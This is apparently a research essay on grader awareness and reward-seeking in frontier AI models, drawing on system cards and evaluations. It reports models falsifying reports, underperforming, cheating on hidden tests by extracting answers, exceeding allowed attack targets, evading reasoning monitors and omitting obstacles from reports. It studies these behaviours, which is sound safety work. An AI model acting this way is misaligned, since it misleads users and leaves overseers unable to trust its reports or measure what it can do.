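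A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, so metagaming isn't the same as reward-seeking. In one test, the model fills in a survey privately and then gives a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if its answers look too power-seeking. As training went on, the model considered more theories of what the environment might reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

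OpenAI also reports that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments throughout this period. If so, o3 became more focused on its graders while rarely succeeding at obvious hacks. This is evidence against the idea that reward-seeking arises only when models often exploit loopholes. Loopholes may still have mattered, because a grader can reward something users don't want without anyone calling the result a hack. For example, an AI judge might score confident summaries slightly higher. Nobody has yet repeated a run like o3's with better graders to see whether the model's focus on them still grows.

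Safety training had uneven effects on the released o3. On a task where the agent can't succeed and might falsely claim that it has, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. On a test that gives the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the report-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in this last test had become honest for reasons unrelated to grading or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. Such thoughts rarely appear in writing in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed them in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

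### Looking inside the model

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders that models do not write down. Its researchers use a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. Its descriptions are sometimes made up, so the researchers treat them as leads rather than as a transcript of the model's thoughts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early versions of the model that wondered in writing what an unnamed grader would check. One was adding a post to a business's social media scheduler. It reread the user's instructions, listed what the grader would probably look for, and used the list to decide whether to add a signature. Another had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. It speculated that the grader's clock might be running behind, and did not ask the user about the date.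 Anthropic found this concerning because it implied that the model cared more about looking successful than about succeeding.

The final version showed no clear examples of this in its written reasoning. But the researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and examined the model's internal activity at 50 points in each. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, they found signs of grader awareness that nothing in the prompt had elicited and that the model never put into words. In 0.5% of them, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. Meanwhile, its visible behaviour improved. When Anthropic asked models to summarise flawed coding work, Opus 4.8 left out important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

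The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, bears more directly on gameable signals. Anthropic sorted its coding environments by the risk that a model would exploit the AI models grading its work. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk environments, and it grew there during training. Awareness that looked exploitative was almost entirely confined to those environments. Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised the card, reports that about 24% of episodes in high-risk environments showed grader awareness of any kind and 6% showed the exploitative kind.

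This is the expected result if gameable graders teach models to think about graders. But the two groups of environments also differed in other ways. An AI judge that scores the model's manner gives the model more reason to think about the grader than a simple unit test does, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

Anthropic then suppressed the internal patterns associated with grader awareness and found that the model's reward fell. The model also became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. The substance of its code mostly stayed the same. So the model was earning some of its reward in these environments by acting on beliefs about the grader, though the resulting behaviour was closer to flattery than to sabotage.

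Grader awareness was low when Anthropic staff used the model for coding, which fits the idea that the model's thoughts about graders depend on cues in its training environments. But when the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the mannerisms faded much more than the awareness did, so something besides awareness must also have caused them. All these measurements come from a version of the model other than the released one.

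### Visible cheating and invisible motives

Released models can cheat often enough to spoil the tests they are given. METR (2026), which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the agent hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

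METR usually reports the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. The gameable signal therefore matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the model can do, whatever the model's motives are.

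An agent that wants a high score would look for the hidden tests, but so would one that has learned to treat every obstacle as part of the puzzle, so the cheating doesn't show which motive a model has. METR adds that the wording of its tasks and prompts may influence how often models cheat.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. There was already a hint of this in Sol, which mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Apollo Research findings reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

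The next model, GPT-6 Astra, is the kind of case METR had in mind. OpenAI built a test based on an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It checks whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports, however, that in the UK AI Security Institute's own simulations, Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of bounds.

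Astra may therefore have learned to respect limits in situations like OpenAI's test but not in others. These rates can't show whether it respected limits in the test out of habit or because it recognised what the test was for.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, continues the trend. OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It also reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and more often left known obstacles out of its reports. The model could omit obstacles because it wants its work to look finished, or merely because it has picked up the habit of writing tidy reports. Telling these explanations apart would require changing what the model believes about its grader, as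 the Apollo team did with o3, but a model that is good at recognising tests may also notice that its beliefs have been changed.

### Turner's predictions

Turner's December 2025 post includes two predictions that a published result could refute. They concern whether a system chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time, whether this behavior emerges from standard training, and whether the system tries to influence the reward signal itself.

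The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, but this doesn't meet the 70% condition, because breaking the promise is how the agent finishes its task in that test. The agent gives up honesty for both the task and the reward. The tests of coding style don't meet the condition either, because the program works whether it uses comprehensions or loops. The request for an odd number comes closest, since a model that answers with an even one has failed the task to please the grader. Across their tests of this more direct kind, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts, which is well short of 70% even though the tests were designed to bring out this behaviour.

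The evidence about standard training is stronger. OpenAI was trying to make o3 more capable, and nobody set out to make it care about graders. Turner could object that a checkpoint without safety training is unfinished, but it still came from ordinary training, which makes it very different from a model that researchers taught to misbehave. The gpt-oss-120b hacker is a weaker case because Redwood trained it to be an example of a model that hacks.

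Redwood's models influenced the training signal by editing test files, which is reward tampering, but their training had rewarded exactly that. The o3 checkpoints looked for grading scripts and read them, in up to a third of samples on some tests, and Sol extracted information about hidden tests. Both are cheating, but neither changes the grader. The model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* did rewrite its own reward without any training on that act, but only very rarely. No model in this evidence meets all three conditions, so the evidence so far does not contradict Turner's predictions.

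They could survive for a long time even if reward-seeking became common. The contrastive method detects whether a model's beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, which could happen for several reasons. The model might take the grader's preferences as the best definition of the task, want to avoid retraining, or want reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate these reasons. Only the last would make the model a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Finding one would take a different experiment, such as giving the calendar agent a way to record a perfect score without touching the calendar, and convincing it that the score is real and that fixing the calendar will earn nothing.

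A developer has reason to worry even without knowing whether the model aims at reward. The late o3 checkpoint would keep its promise about nine times in ten on an honesty test if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but it would break its promise almost as often when working for a customer if it believed that only finished work counted. Both results would be accurate, so to predict how the model will behave for the customer, the developer needs to know how the model believes the customer will check its work.
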